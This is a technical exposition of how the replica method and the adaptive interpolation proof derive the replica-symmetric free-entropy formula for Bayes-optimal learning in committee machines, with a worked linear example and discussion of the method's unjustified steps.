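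The theorem of Aubin and colleagues requires a prior with bounded support and a bounded activation function, and the example has neither because its weights are Gaussian and its network is linear. Aubin and colleagues remark that approximation arguments remove both restrictions, but the example does not depend on that remark or on their unproved inequality, because the determinant verifies it directly. After the reduction to one direction, the example satisfies the weaker hypotheses of the $K=1$ theorem of Barbier and colleagues, which allow Gaussian weights and unbounded outputs.

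## How the replica method arrives at the formula

Physicists found the replica-symmetric formula about 25 years before anyone proved it. They used the replica method, which obtains the average of a logarithm from averages of whole-number powers. Aubin and colleagues repeat the calculation for general two-layer models to guess the formula, which they then prove by other means. Three steps of the calculation have no justification: exchanging two limits, extending a function from the whole numbers down to zero, and assuming that a certain maximum is symmetric.

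### From spin glasses to committee machines

In a spin glass, the interactions between atoms are random but fixed, so to find the free energy of a typical sample one averages the logarithm of the partition function over the interactions. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson introduced replicas for this problem in 1975, and David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied them that year to a model in which every pair of atoms interacts. Their solution assumed symmetry between the replicas and gave a negative entropy at low temperature. This is impossible when each magnetic moment takes only two values, because the entropy is then the logarithm of a number of states. Giorgio Parisi later found the correct solution by dropping the assumption of symmetry.

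In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky applied replicas to the Hopfield model, a neural network that stores memories, with neurons in place of the magnetic moments. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner applied the method to the space of weights instead. She asked how many randomly labelled examples a perceptron (a network with a single layer of weights) can fit, and computed the volume of the set of weights that fit them all. Gardner and Bernard Derrida then considered a perceptron that learns from labels supplied by another perceptron, which is the teacher-student model with one hidden unit.

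Replica calculations for committee machines followed in stages. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review of this literature, includes a 1992 calculation by Schwarze and coworkers for a committee machine with three hidden units that learns from a single perceptron. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning Large Committee Machine*, Schwarze and Hertz applied the replica method to committees in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. The hidden units of such a network are uncorrelated, and the network behaves much like a perceptron.

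When every hidden unit receives the whole input, the units are correlated, which makes the calculation harder. Physicists first used the annealed approximation, which replaces $\mathbb{E}\ln\mathcal Z$ with $\ln\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z$. Schwarze carried out the full calculation in 1993, and Aubin and colleagues credit it as the first for the committee machine. A companion paper by Schwarze and Hertz, *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, compares the two methods. The annealed approximation gave the right overall picture of learning, but it placed the sudden drops in error at quite different numbers of examples than the full calculation did. It also did not capture how the error remaining before the drop depends on temperature.

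Schwarze draws the student network at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its training error divided by a temperature. At zero temperature and with noiseless labels, only networks that fit every example remain, each with its prior weight. This is the Bayes-optimal posterior, so the formula for the committee machine covers that case. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1998) extended the method to smooth hidden units whose outputs the network adds up.

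### Powers of the partition function

For a small number $p$, the power $\mathcal Z^p=e^{p\ln\mathcal Z}$ is close to $1+p\ln\mathcal Z$. Averaging and taking the logarithm gives the replica trick:

$$\mathbb{E}\ln\mathcal Z_n=\lim_{p\to0}\frac1p\ln\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal Z_n^p .$$

This identity is exact at every $n$. It helps because, when $p$ is a whole number, the moment $\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$ is much easier to compute than the average of the logarithm. The power $\mathcal Z_n^p$ is then a product of $p$ identical integrals, one for each of $p$ copies of the student's weights, $w^1,\dots,w^p$, called replicas.

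The average over the data brings in one more copy. Given the inputs $X$, the probability density of the labels is $\mathcal Z_n(X,Y)$ itself, so averaging over the labels multiplies by another factor of $\mathcal Z_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal Z_n^p=\mathbb{E}_X\int dY\;\mathcal Z_n(X,Y)^{p+1}.$$

The extra factor is the integral over the teacher's weights, $w^0$. The student uses the same prior and output channel that produced the data, so $w^0$ enters the expression in the same way as the weights of the $p$ replicas, and we can treat the teacher as one more replica.

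### Averaging over the data

Fix all $p+1$ weight matrices and look at one example. Replica $a$ has the hidden inputs $z^a=X_\mu w^a/\sqrt n$. They are sums of independent Gaussian numbers, so the hidden inputs of all replicas are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances are the overlaps

$$Q^{ab}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^a (w_i^b)^{\mathsf T},$$

which are $K\times K$ matrices. Together they form one matrix $Q$ with $(p+1)K$ rows. The examples are independent, so each contributes the same factor:

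$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal Z_n^p=\mathbb{E}_{w^0,\dots,w^p}\big[J(Q)^m\big],\qquad J(Q)=\int dy\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,Q)}\prod_{a=0}^pP_{\rm out}(y\mid z^a).$$

The weights now matter only through $Q$. With $n=10^4$, $K=2$ and $p=3$, this replaces 80,000 weights with 36 distinct overlaps. However, the replicas no longer separate. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, describes this as the general pattern of replica calculations, in which the replicas start out independent and the average over the random data correlates them.

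### Energy, entropy and the saddle point

Next, group the weights by their overlaps. Let $V_n(Q)$ be the probability density of the overlap matrix when all $p+1$ weight matrices come from the prior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal Z_n^p=\int dQ\;V_n(Q)\,J(Q)^{m}.$$

Physicists call $J^m$ the energy term, because it measures how well replicas with overlaps $Q$ agree on the labels, and $V_n$ the entropy term, because it measures how many weight matrices have those overlaps.

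To compute $V_n$, one writes the constraint on each overlap as a delta function and expands it in Fourier modes. This introduces one conjugate variable $\hat Q$ for each overlap. The constraints then appear as sums in an exponent, so the $n$ rows of the weight matrices become independent, and each contributes the same factor

$$I(\hat Q)=\mathbb{E}_{w^0,\dots,w^p\sim P_0}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{a,b=0}^p (w^a)^{\mathsf T}\hat Q^{ab}w^b\Big),$$

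where each $w^a$ is now a single row with $K$ entries.

Everything in the exponent is proportional to $n$, while the number of integration variables stays fixed. The largest value of the integrand therefore dominates the integral, and for whole numbers $p$

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal Z_n^p=\sup_Q\inf_{\hat Q}\Big\{\alpha\ln J(Q)+\ln I(\hat Q)-\tfrac12\sum_{a,b=0}^p\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat Q^{ab}Q^{ba}\big)\Big\}.$$

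This is the saddle-point method. Strictly speaking, the conjugate variables run along the imaginary axis, and Loureiro notes that a longer analysis can treat this properly.

### Replica symmetry

The number of replicas is still built into the size of $Q$, so setting $p$ to a value near zero has no meaning yet. To proceed, we have to guess the form of the optimum. The replica-symmetric ansatz is that all replicas look alike:

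$$Q^{aa}=Q_0,\qquad Q^{ab}=q\ \ (a\neq b),$$

and likewise $\hat Q^{aa}=\hat Q_0$ and $\hat Q^{ab}=\hat q$, with all four symmetric $K\times K$ matrices. In terms of the posterior, this means that any two independent samples have the same overlap $q$.

Under this assumption both factors simplify. Gaussian vectors with these covariances have the form $z^a=q^{1/2}\xi+(Q_0-q)^{1/2}u^a$, where all replicas share $\xi$ and each has its own $u^a$. Given $\xi$, the replicas are independent and contribute identical factors:

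$$J=\int dy\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\int\mathcal Du\;P_{\rm out}\big(y\mid q^{1/2}\xi+(Q_0-q)^{1/2}u\big)\Big]^{p+1}.$$

The prior factor separates by the Gaussian identity $e^{\frac12x^{\mathsf T}Mx}=\mathbb{E}_\xi\, e^{\xi^{\mathsf T}M^{1/2}x}$, which physicists call the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation. Applying it to the sum of the $p+1$ rows gives

$$I=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\int dP_0(w)\,\exp\Big(\xi^{\mathsf T}\hat q^{1/2}w-\tfrac12w^{\mathsf T}(\hat q-\hat Q_0)w\Big)\Big]^{p+1}.$$

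The remaining term is $-\frac{p+1}2\mathrm{Tr}(\hat Q_0Q_0)-\frac{p(p+1)}2\mathrm{Tr}(\hat qq)$. The number $p$ now appears only as an ordinary variable, so we can let it approach zero.

### Letting p go to zero

At $p=0$ the moment is $\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^0=1$, so the expression in braces must vanish at its optimum. There $J=1$, because the probabilities of all labels add up to one, and what remains is

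$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\frac12w^{\mathsf T}\hat Q_0w}-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat Q_0Q_0).$$

It is stationary at $\hat Q_0=0$ and $Q_0=\mathbb{E}[ww^{\mathsf T}]=\rho$, where its value is zero, as required. Both matrices change slightly as $p$ moves away from zero, but this change has no first-order effect on the value because the point is stationary.

The free entropy is the coefficient of $p$. Write $A(\xi)$ for the square bracket in $I$ and $B(y,\xi)$ for the one in $J$, at $\hat Q_0=0$ and $Q_0=\rho$. The derivative of $A^{p+1}$ with respect to $p$ at zero is $A\ln A$. The function $A(\xi)$, multiplied by the standard Gaussian density, is exactly the density of the noisy copy $Y_0=\hat q^{1/2}W_0+Z_0$ in the weight problem. Hence

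$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[A\ln A]=\mathbb{E}_{Y_0}\ln A(Y_0)=\psi_{P_0}(\hat q).$$

In the same way, $B(y,\xi)$ is the probability of the label $y$ for someone who knows only $V=\xi$ in the label problem, and $\int dy\,\mathbb{E}_\xi[B\ln B]=\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q;\rho)$. The trace term contributes $-\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat qq)$. Adding them up gives

$$\psi_{P_0}(\hat q)+\alpha\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q;\rho)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\hat qq),$$

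which is the replica-symmetric potential, with $\hat q$ in the role of $r$. The two auxiliary problems thus come from the power $p+1$. One factor of $A$ or $B$ belongs to the teacher and supplies the true distribution of the observations, and the logarithm comes from the student.

The saddle-point method gives a stationary point but leaves open whether to maximise or minimise. Aubin and colleagues call this a known ambiguity of the method, and choose the order that gives their theorem. In this model we can also carry the order over from whole numbers $p$, where one maximises over overlaps and minimises over conjugates. The $p+1$ replicas form $p(p+1)/2$ pairs, which is positive for every positive $p$, so the order stays the same as $p\to0$ and gives $\sup_q\inf_r$. As the convexity argument showed, this equals the $\sup_r\inf_q$ of the theorem. Models without a teacher have $p(p-1)/2$ pairs,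 which becomes negative below $p=1$. This is why physicists working on spin glasses minimise where one would expect them to maximise.

### The linear example at every p

The example of two linear hidden units, which reduces to one linear unit with standard Gaussian weights, $\alpha=1$ and label noise $\Delta=\frac12$, is simple enough to follow the whole calculation at any $p$. The overlaps now form a $(p+1)\times(p+1)$ matrix of numbers. The density of such a matrix for Gaussian weights is the Wishart distribution, which gives

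$$\frac1n\ln V_n(Q)\to\tfrac12\big[\ln\det Q-\mathrm{Tr}\,Q+p+1\big].$$

Ahr and colleagues find the same half-logarithm of a determinant for weight vectors of fixed length. For a symmetric matrix of overlaps, $\det Q=(Q_0-q)^p(Q_0+pq)$. The label integral is also Gaussian, so the function to maximise is

$$\tfrac12\big[p\ln(Q_0-q)+\ln(Q_0+pq)-(p+1)(Q_0-1)\big]-\tfrac12\big[p\ln\big(2\pi(Q_0-q+\tfrac12)\big)+\ln(1+p)\big].$$

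Its maximum is at $Q_0-q=\frac12$ and $Q_0+pq=1$ for every $p$, and there it equals

$$-\tfrac p2\big(\ln4\pi-\tfrac12\big)-\tfrac12\ln(1+p).$$

| Replicas $p$ | Self-overlap $Q_0$ | Overlap $q$ | $\frac1{np}\ln\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$ for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.125 | −1.247 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | −1.290 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | −1.362 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.333 | −1.421 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.455 | −1.492 |
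| → 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.516 |

The last row reproduces the overlap $\frac12$ and the free entropy $-\frac14-\frac12\ln(4\pi)$ found earlier. The row for $p=1$ gives the annealed approximation, which is too high by about 0.15. A larger $p$ gives more weight to data sets whose labels have a high probability density. In this model those data sets have small labels, which shorter teacher vectors tend to produce. $Q_0$ is therefore below its prior value of one when $p>0$ and equals one at $p=0$.

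A direct calculation confirms every row. Given the inputs, the labels are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma=\frac12I+\frac1nXX^{\mathsf T}$, and so

$$\int dY\,\mathcal Z_n^{p+1}=(2\pi)^{-pm/2}(1+p)^{-m/2}(\det\Sigma)^{-p/2}.$$

By the Marchenko–Pastur law, $\frac1n\ln\det\Sigma$ tends to $\ln2-\frac12$. The log-determinant varies between data sets only by order one, so averaging over $X$ changes nothing at leading order. The result is the same function of $p$, for fractional as well as whole $p$. All three unjustified steps are therefore correct in this example, but we know this only because we can solve the model without them.

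### The steps without a justification

Loureiro writes that most manipulations in the replica method can be made rigorous with additional work, but not the exchange of limits or the continuation from whole numbers.

The replica trick takes $p\to0$ before $n\to\infty$, but the saddle-point method takes $n\to\infty$ at fixed $p$. The order can change the result. Suppose $\mathcal Z_n=1$ on a fraction $1/n$ of data sets and $\mathcal Z_n=e^{-n}$ on the rest. The free entropy then tends to $-1$, but for any fixed $p>0$ the rare data sets dominate the moment $\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$, and $\frac1{np}\ln\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$ tends to $0$. Exchanging the limits does not change the result if unusual data sets are rare enough, for instance if $\ln\mathcal Z_n$ has Gaussian tails with a width of order $\sqrt n$.

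*Continuing from whole numbers to zero.* A function's values at whole numbers do not fix its slope at zero. Adding $\sin(\pi p)$ leaves those values unchanged but changes the slope by $\pi$. For a committee machine at finite $n$ this is not a problem, because $\mathcal Z_n$ lies between zero and one, so its whole-number moments determine its distribution. But the method uses only the limits of $\frac1n\ln\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$ as $n\to\infty$, and taking these limits can lose information. Suppose $\mathcal Z_n=1$ on a fraction $e^{-n/2}$ of data sets and $e^{-n}$ on the rest. The limit is then $-\frac12$ for every whole number $p\ge1$, but $-p$ for $p<\frac12$, and only the slope of this second part gives the true free entropy, $-1$.

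The replica-symmetric formula assumes that the maximiser is unchanged when we relabel the replicas. The function we maximise has this symmetry, but its maximisers need not. For example, $-(x^2-1)^2$ is unchanged when we replace $x$ with $-x$, but its maxima are at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, not at the symmetric point $x=0$.

In some network models, assuming replica symmetry gives badly wrong answers. For a parity machine with many hidden units, *Statistical mechanics of a multilayered neural network* gives a storage capacity of $K^2$ examples per weight under replica symmetry, where $K$ is the number of hidden units. Partly breaking the symmetry gives $\ln K/\ln2$, which matches a theoretical upper bound. At $K=10$ the two expressions are 100 and about 3.3. Schwarze and Hertz found a less severe problem in committee machines with $\pm1$ weights. Their symmetric solution had negative entropy in one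 region, and they concluded that describing the poorly generalising state at large sample ratios probably requires breaking the symmetry.

### Why symmetry is the right guess for a Bayes-optimal student

For a student who knows the model, there is a good reason to expect symmetry. It comes from the Nishimori identity, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori, who found it in spin glasses. In its general form it covers several posterior samples at once. Let $w^1,\dots,w^k$ be independent samples from the posterior, given the data. Then

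$$\mathbb{E}\big\langle g(Y,w^1,\dots,w^{k-1},w^k)\big\rangle=\mathbb{E}\big\langle g(Y,w^1,\dots,w^{k-1},W^*)\big\rangle$$

for every bounded continuous function $g$, which may also depend on the inputs.

By Bayes' rule, drawing the weights and then the labels gives the same joint distribution as drawing the labels and then the weights from the posterior. So, given the data, $W^*$ is a sample from the posterior, independent of $w^1,\dots,w^{k-1}$, and replacing $w^k$ by $W^*$ changes no expectation. The argument uses Bayes-optimality only to identify the student's posterior with the true conditional distribution of the weights. The identity fails if the student assumes the wrong prior or noise level.

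The identity forces several relations on the overlaps:

- The self-overlap of a posterior sample has the same distribution as that of the teacher. The teacher's self-overlap is an average over $n$ independent rows, so both tend to $\rho$. This is the value of $Q_0$ that the limit $p\to0$ produced.
- The overlap between two posterior samples has the same distribution as the overlap between one sample and the teacher.
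- The average overlap with the teacher equals the average overlap of the posterior mean with itself, so it is symmetric with no negative eigenvalue. Its difference from $\rho$ is the error matrix, which has no negative eigenvalue either. This is the range $0\preceq q\preceq\rho$ in the formula.

Aubin carries out the replica calculation for a student whose prior and channel may differ from the teacher's. Even with replica symmetry, it needs four overlap matrices: the teacher with itself, a student with itself, a student with the teacher, and two students with each other. For the Bayes-optimal student, the relations above leave only $q$ unknown.

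Replica symmetry requires the overlap to take a single value, which does not follow from the two distributions being equal. Their equality does mean that any spread in the overlap between samples also appears in the overlap with the truth. The overlap with the truth is easier to control, because its average is a derivative of the free entropy. The proof that the overlaps concentrate starts from this fact, and it also needs the faint noisy copy of the weights as side information.

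The faint copy matters in the committee machine because the posterior does not change when two hidden units swap places. Suppose there are two units, and enough examples for the student to tell them apart. A posterior sample then lists the units in the teacher's order or in the reverse order, each with probability one half. The overlap matrix does not concentrate, because its large entries can lie either on the diagonal or off it. The faint copy selects one order, so the overlap matrix concentrates on a single value. The lack of concentration without the copy does not affect the limiting free entropy. Reordering the units in each replica separately produces at most $(K!)^{p+1}$ equivalent maxima, and the logarithm of that number vanishes after division by $n$.

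Proving that the overlaps concentrate would not make the replica calculation rigorous, because the exchange of limits and the continuation in $p$ would still need justification. The correctness of the final formula does not justify those steps either. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for one hidden unit without computing any moments of the partition function, so their theorem establishes the limit of $f_n$ but implies nothing about $\mathbb{E}\mathcal Z_n^p$ for small $p$. The same steps gave an incorrect storage capacity of $K^2$ for the parity machine, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes that case from the correct ones.

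## The proof by adaptive interpolation

Adaptive interpolation proves the replica-symmetric formula by gradually changing the original model into the weight problem and the label problem. At the end of this path, the unknowns separate into small groups and the free entropy consists of $\psi$ and $\Psi$ terms. The remaining step is to work out how much the free entropy changed along the path.

Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli introduced interpolation for spin glasses in 2002, and it eventually led Michel Talagrand to a proof of Parisi's formula. In the classical version, the interpolation path is a straight line fixed in advance. Barbier and Macris (2017), in *The adaptive interpolation method*, made the path adjustable so it can follow the overlap of the model. They moved along it in many small steps and at first called the method stochastic interpolation. Barbier and colleagues replaced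 the steps with a continuous path for the model with one hidden unit, and Aubin and colleagues extended this to several units.

### The hypotheses

Aubin and colleagues prove the formula for $K$ hidden units under three hypotheses:

- H1: The prior $P_0$ has bounded support, so no weight exceeds a fixed size.
- H2: The activation $\varphi_{\rm out}(h,a)$ turns the $K$ hidden inputs $h$ and a random number $a$ into a label. It is bounded and twice continuously differentiable in $h$, with bounded first and second derivatives.
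- H3: The entries of the inputs $X$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The labels also include Gaussian noise, $Y_\mu = \varphi_{\rm out}(h_\mu,A_\mu)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu$ with $\Delta>0$. For more than one unit, the theorem further assumes an inequality that Aubin and colleagues do not prove. The committee machine violates H2 because the sign function is discontinuous at zero, so the theorem applies to it only through the approximation arguments described below.

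### The interpolating model

Let $t$ run from $0$ to $1$. At time $t$, the hidden inputs of example $\mu$ are

$$S_{t,\mu}=\sqrt{1-t}\;h_\mu+R_2(t)^{1/2}V_\mu+\big(t\rho-R_2(t)+2s_nI\big)^{1/2}U^*_\mu ,$$

where $V_\mu$ and $U_\mu^*$ are vectors of $K$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, $I$ is the identity matrix and $s_n$ is a small number that tends to zero as $n$ grows. The student knows $X$ and $V$ but not $W^*$ or $U^*$, and receives two kinds of observation:

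$$Y_{t,\mu}\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid S_{t,\mu}),\qquad Y'_{t,i}=R_1(t)^{1/2}W_i^*+Z_i' .$$

There is one label $Y_{t,\mu}$ for each of the $m$ examples, and one noisy copy $Y'_{t,i}$ for each of the $n$ rows of weights. Two matrix-valued functions of time, $r(t)$ and $q(t)$, set the strengths:

$$R_1(t)=\epsilon_1+\int_0^t r(v)\,dv,\qquad R_2(t)=\epsilon_2+\int_0^t q(v)\,dv .$$

The proof chooses these two functions only at the end.

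If we ignore the small terms for now, the model at $t=0$ is the original one, with added copies of the weights that carry no information. At $t=1$ the data matrix $X$ no longer appears. The labels depend only on $V$ and $U^*$, and the weights appear only in their noisy copies, so the model splits into $m$ separate label problems and $n$ separate weight problems. For every $t$, the three parts of $S_{t,\mu}$ add up to a covariance close to $\rho$, so changing $t$ changes how much each part contributes but barely affects the typical size of the hidden inputs.

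Let $f_{n,\epsilon}(t)$ be the free entropy of the interpolating model. Its values at the two ends are

$$f_{n,\epsilon}(0)=f_n-\tfrac K2+o(1),$$

$$f_{n,\epsilon}(1)=\psi_{P_0}\Big(\int_0^1 r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}\Big(\int_0^1 q\,dt;\rho\Big)-\tfrac12\int_0^1\mathrm{Tr}(\rho r)\,dt-\tfrac K2+o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The constant $-\frac K2$ comes from the noise in the copies of the weights and cancels when we compare the two ends.

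The matrices $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are a small perturbation, with eigenvalues between $s_n$ and $2s_n$. The first gives the student weak, noisy observations of the weights from the start of the interpolation. The second gives a little information about the hidden inputs, and the term $2s_nI$ keeps the last matrix square root well defined. Bounding the derivatives of the free entropy with respect to $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ shows that the perturbation changes it by at most a constant times $s_n$. The derivative with respect to $\epsilon_1$ is minus half the error matrix, as found earlier, and H1 bounds it. The derivative with respect to $\epsilon_2$ contains gradients of $\ln P_{\rm out}$, which H2 controls.

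### How the free entropy changes along the path

Write $u_y(x)=\ln P_{\rm out}(y\mid x)$, and let $s_{t,\mu}$ be the hidden inputs computed from a posterior sample $(w,u)$ instead of the truth $(W^*,U^*)$. Define

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^m\nabla u_{Y_{t,\mu}}(s_{t,\mu})\,\nabla u_{Y_{t,\mu}}(S_{t,\mu})^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the labels are to the hidden inputs. Its average in the label problem is $2\alpha\nabla\Psi$, so $F$ plays the same role for $r$ as the overlap $Q$ does for $q$.

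With one hidden unit, the time derivative has three parts. The real hidden inputs lose weight, which changes the free entropy at the rate $-\frac12\mathbb{E}\langle FQ\rangle$. The known Gaussian part gains weight and contributes $+\frac12q\,\mathbb{E}\langle F\rangle$. The copies of the weights become clearer, and by the I-MMSE theorem this contributes $-\frac12r(\rho-\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle)$. We add the three, write $F$ as $(F-r)+r$ and collect terms. The general result for $K$ units is

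$$\frac{df_{n,\epsilon}}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big\langle\mathrm{Tr}\big[(F-r(t))(Q-q(t))\big]\Big\rangle+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big[r(t)(q(t)-\rho)\big]+o(1).$$

This calculation mainly uses Gaussian integration by parts, the rule that $\mathbb{E}[Xg(X)]=\mathbb{E}[g'(X)]$ for a standard Gaussian $X$. Applying this rule to the entries of the data matrix relies on H3. It also requires differentiating $\ln P_{\rm out}$ and its gradient with respect to the hidden inputs, which relies on the smoothness in H2.

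The integration by parts leaves behind one extra term. For one unit, up to a constant factor, it is the average of a product of three factors:

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_\mu\frac{P_{\rm out}''(Y_{t,\mu}\mid S_{t,\mu})}{P_{\rm out}(Y_{t,\mu}\mid S_{t,\mu})},\qquad \frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i\big(W_i^{*2}-\rho\big),\qquad \frac1n\ln\mathcal Z_{n,\epsilon}(t).$$

The probabilities of all labels add up to one, so their second derivatives add up to zero. The sum over examples therefore averages to zero when the weights and the hidden inputs are fixed, so we can subtract the mean $f_{n,\epsilon}(t)$ from the logarithm without changing the result. Both sums are of order one, by the same reasoning as the central limit theorem, while the logarithm minus its mean tends to zero because the free entropy of a single large data set is close to its average. The extra term therefore vanishes. This step needs H1, H2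 and H3.

Integrating the derivative from $0$ to $1$ and inserting the values at the two ends gives

$$f_n=\psi_{P_0}\Big(\int_0^1 r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}\Big(\int_0^1 q\,dt;\rho\Big)-\tfrac12\int_0^1\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\,dt+\mathcal R+o(1),$$

$$\mathcal R=\tfrac12\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\Big\langle\mathrm{Tr}\big[(F-r)(Q-q)\big]\Big\rangle dt .$$

When $r$ and $q$ are constant, everything except the remainder $\mathcal R$ is the replica-symmetric potential $f_{\rm RS}(q,r)$. In simpler problems, such as estimating a vector from a noisy table of products of its entries, both factors in the remainder are the same quantity, so the remainder is a square and its sign immediately gives one of the two bounds. Here $F$ and $Q$ are different quantities, and the product has no obvious sign. Barbier and colleagues therefore had to extend the earlier method, using a potential that depends on both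 $q$ and $r$ so that they could use convexity in each.

### Why the overlap concentrates

The remainder vanishes if $Q$ stays close to a fixed value and $q(t)$ equals that value. Barbier and Macris recall that, for spin glasses, concentration of the overlaps was already known to imply the replica-symmetric solution. But in the usual spin glasses the overlaps concentrate only at high temperature, and even there the proof is hard. For a Bayes-optimal student they concentrate for all parameter values, because the Nishimori identity lets one deduce concentration of the overlaps from concentration of the free entropy.

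For one hidden unit the argument goes as follows. The strength $R_1$ of the noisy copies enters the logarithm of the posterior density, and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to $R_1$, divided by $n$, is

$$\Lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(w_iW_i^*+\frac{w_iZ_i'}{2\sqrt{R_1}}-\frac{w_i^2}{2}\Big),$$

apart from terms that do not depend on $w$.

The first step is to bound how much $\Lambda$ varies between posterior samples for one data set. The second derivative of $\frac1n\ln\mathcal Z$ with respect to $R_1$ is $n$ times the posterior variance of $\Lambda$, plus a correction that can be bounded. The first derivative is bounded on average, so it changes by only a bounded amount as $R_1$ goes from $s_n$ to $2s_n$. The variance, averaged over this window, is therefore at most of order $1/(ns_n)$.

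The next step is to control how much the posterior average $\langle\Lambda\rangle$ varies between data sets. Up to a small correction, $\frac1n\ln\mathcal Z$ is a convex function of $R_1$ with slope $\langle\Lambda\rangle$, and for most data sets it is close to its mean. Two convex functions that are close to each other have nearly the same slope at most points, so $\langle\Lambda\rangle$ is close to its mean for most values of $R_1$ in the window.

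Finally, integration by parts over $Z'$ and the Nishimori identity give

$$\mathbb{E}\big\langle(Q-\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle)^2\big\rangle\le4\,\mathbb{E}\big\langle(\Lambda-\mathbb{E}\langle\Lambda\rangle)^2\big\rangle ,$$

so the overlap concentrates whenever $\Lambda$ does.

This argument controls the overlap for most values of the perturbation but not for every value. At a particular value the model could sit exactly at a phase transition, where two overlaps are equally likely. The proof therefore averages over $\epsilon$, which costs nothing because $f_n$ does not depend on $\epsilon$. For one unit, Barbier and colleagues choose $s_n=\frac12n^{-1/16}$ and prove that

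$$\frac1{s_n^2}\int d\epsilon\int_0^1dt\;\mathbb{E}\big\langle(Q-\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle)^2\big\rangle\le\frac{C}{n^{1/8}} ,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ range over $[s_n,2s_n]$ and $C$ depends only on the activation, the size of the weights and $\alpha$. For several units, Aubin and colleagues adapt a separate result by Barbier on overlap matrices, and the bound becomes $C/n^\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$ that they do not specify.

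These rates are slow. At $n=10^4$, the size Aubin and colleagues simulated, $s_n$ is about $0.28$ and $n^{-1/8}$ is about $0.32$. Reducing $n^{-1/8}$ to $0.01$ requires $n=10^{16}$. The theorem therefore describes the limit and gives no useful error bar for a real network, although the simulations agree closely with the formula.

The concentration argument averages over the strengths $R_1$ and $R_2$, whereas the proof averages over $\epsilon$. The last condition is therefore that, at each time $t$, the map from $\epsilon$ to $(R_1(t),R_2(t))$ must be smooth and invertible, with a Jacobian determinant of at least one so that it does not shrink volumes. An average over $\epsilon$ is then no larger than the corresponding average over the strengths.

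### A path that follows the overlap

To remove the remainder, the proof sets

$$q(t)=\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle_t ,$$

the average overlap in the interpolating model at time $t$. This looks circular, because the overlap at time $t$ depends on $R_2(t)$, which contains the integral of $q$ up to that time. But $q(t)$ is the time derivative of $R_2(t)$, so the condition is a first-order differential equation:

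$$\frac{d}{dt}R_2(t)=\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle_t,\qquad R_2(0)=\epsilon_2 .$$

At finite $n$, H1 and H2 make the right-hand side bounded and continuously differentiable, so there is exactly one solution by the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem. The overlap lies between $0$ and $\rho$ by the Nishimori identity, so $R_2(t)$ is at most $t\rho+2s_nI$ and the interpolating model is well defined up to $t=1$.

With this choice, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the averaged remainder by the average of $\|F-r\|^2$ times the average of $\|Q-\mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle\|^2$. Overlap concentration makes the average involving $Q$ small. The average involving $F$ only has to stay bounded, and this uses H2 again, together with the label noise. The gradient of $\ln P_{\rm out}$ is at most

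$$\frac1\Delta\big(2\sup|\varphi_{\rm out}|+\sqrt\Delta\,|Z_\mu|\big)\sup\|\nabla\varphi_{\rm out}\| .$$

The bound contains a factor $1/\Delta$, so it fails as $\Delta\to0$ and the proof needs some label noise. Aubin and colleagues omit this factor and remark that the bound still holds in that limit. For one hidden unit, the remainder is of order $n^{-1/16}$.

What is left is the sum rule:

$$f_n=\operatorname*{average}_{\epsilon}\Big\{\psi_{P_0}\Big(\int_0^1r\,dt\Big)+\alpha\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}\Big(\int_0^1q\,dt;\rho\Big)-\tfrac12\int_0^1\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\,dt\Big\}+o(1).$$

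It holds for every $r(t)$ that satisfies the condition on the Jacobian, and two different choices of $r$ give the two halves of the theorem.

### The lower bound

For the lower bound, keep $r$ constant. The expression in braces is then exactly the potential at the time-averaged overlap, $f_{\rm RS}\big(\int_0^1q\,dt,\,r\big)$. Whatever that overlap is, the potential there is at least its minimum over $q$, so

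$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}f_n\ge\inf_{0\preceq q\preceq\rho}f_{\rm RS}(q,r)$$

for every $r$, and taking the best $r$ gives the supremum. For one unit, Barbier and colleagues first let $r$ go up to $2\alpha\Psi'_{P_{\rm out}}(\rho;\rho)$, the largest value that the stationarity equations allow, and then show that a larger $r$ does not raise the supremum.

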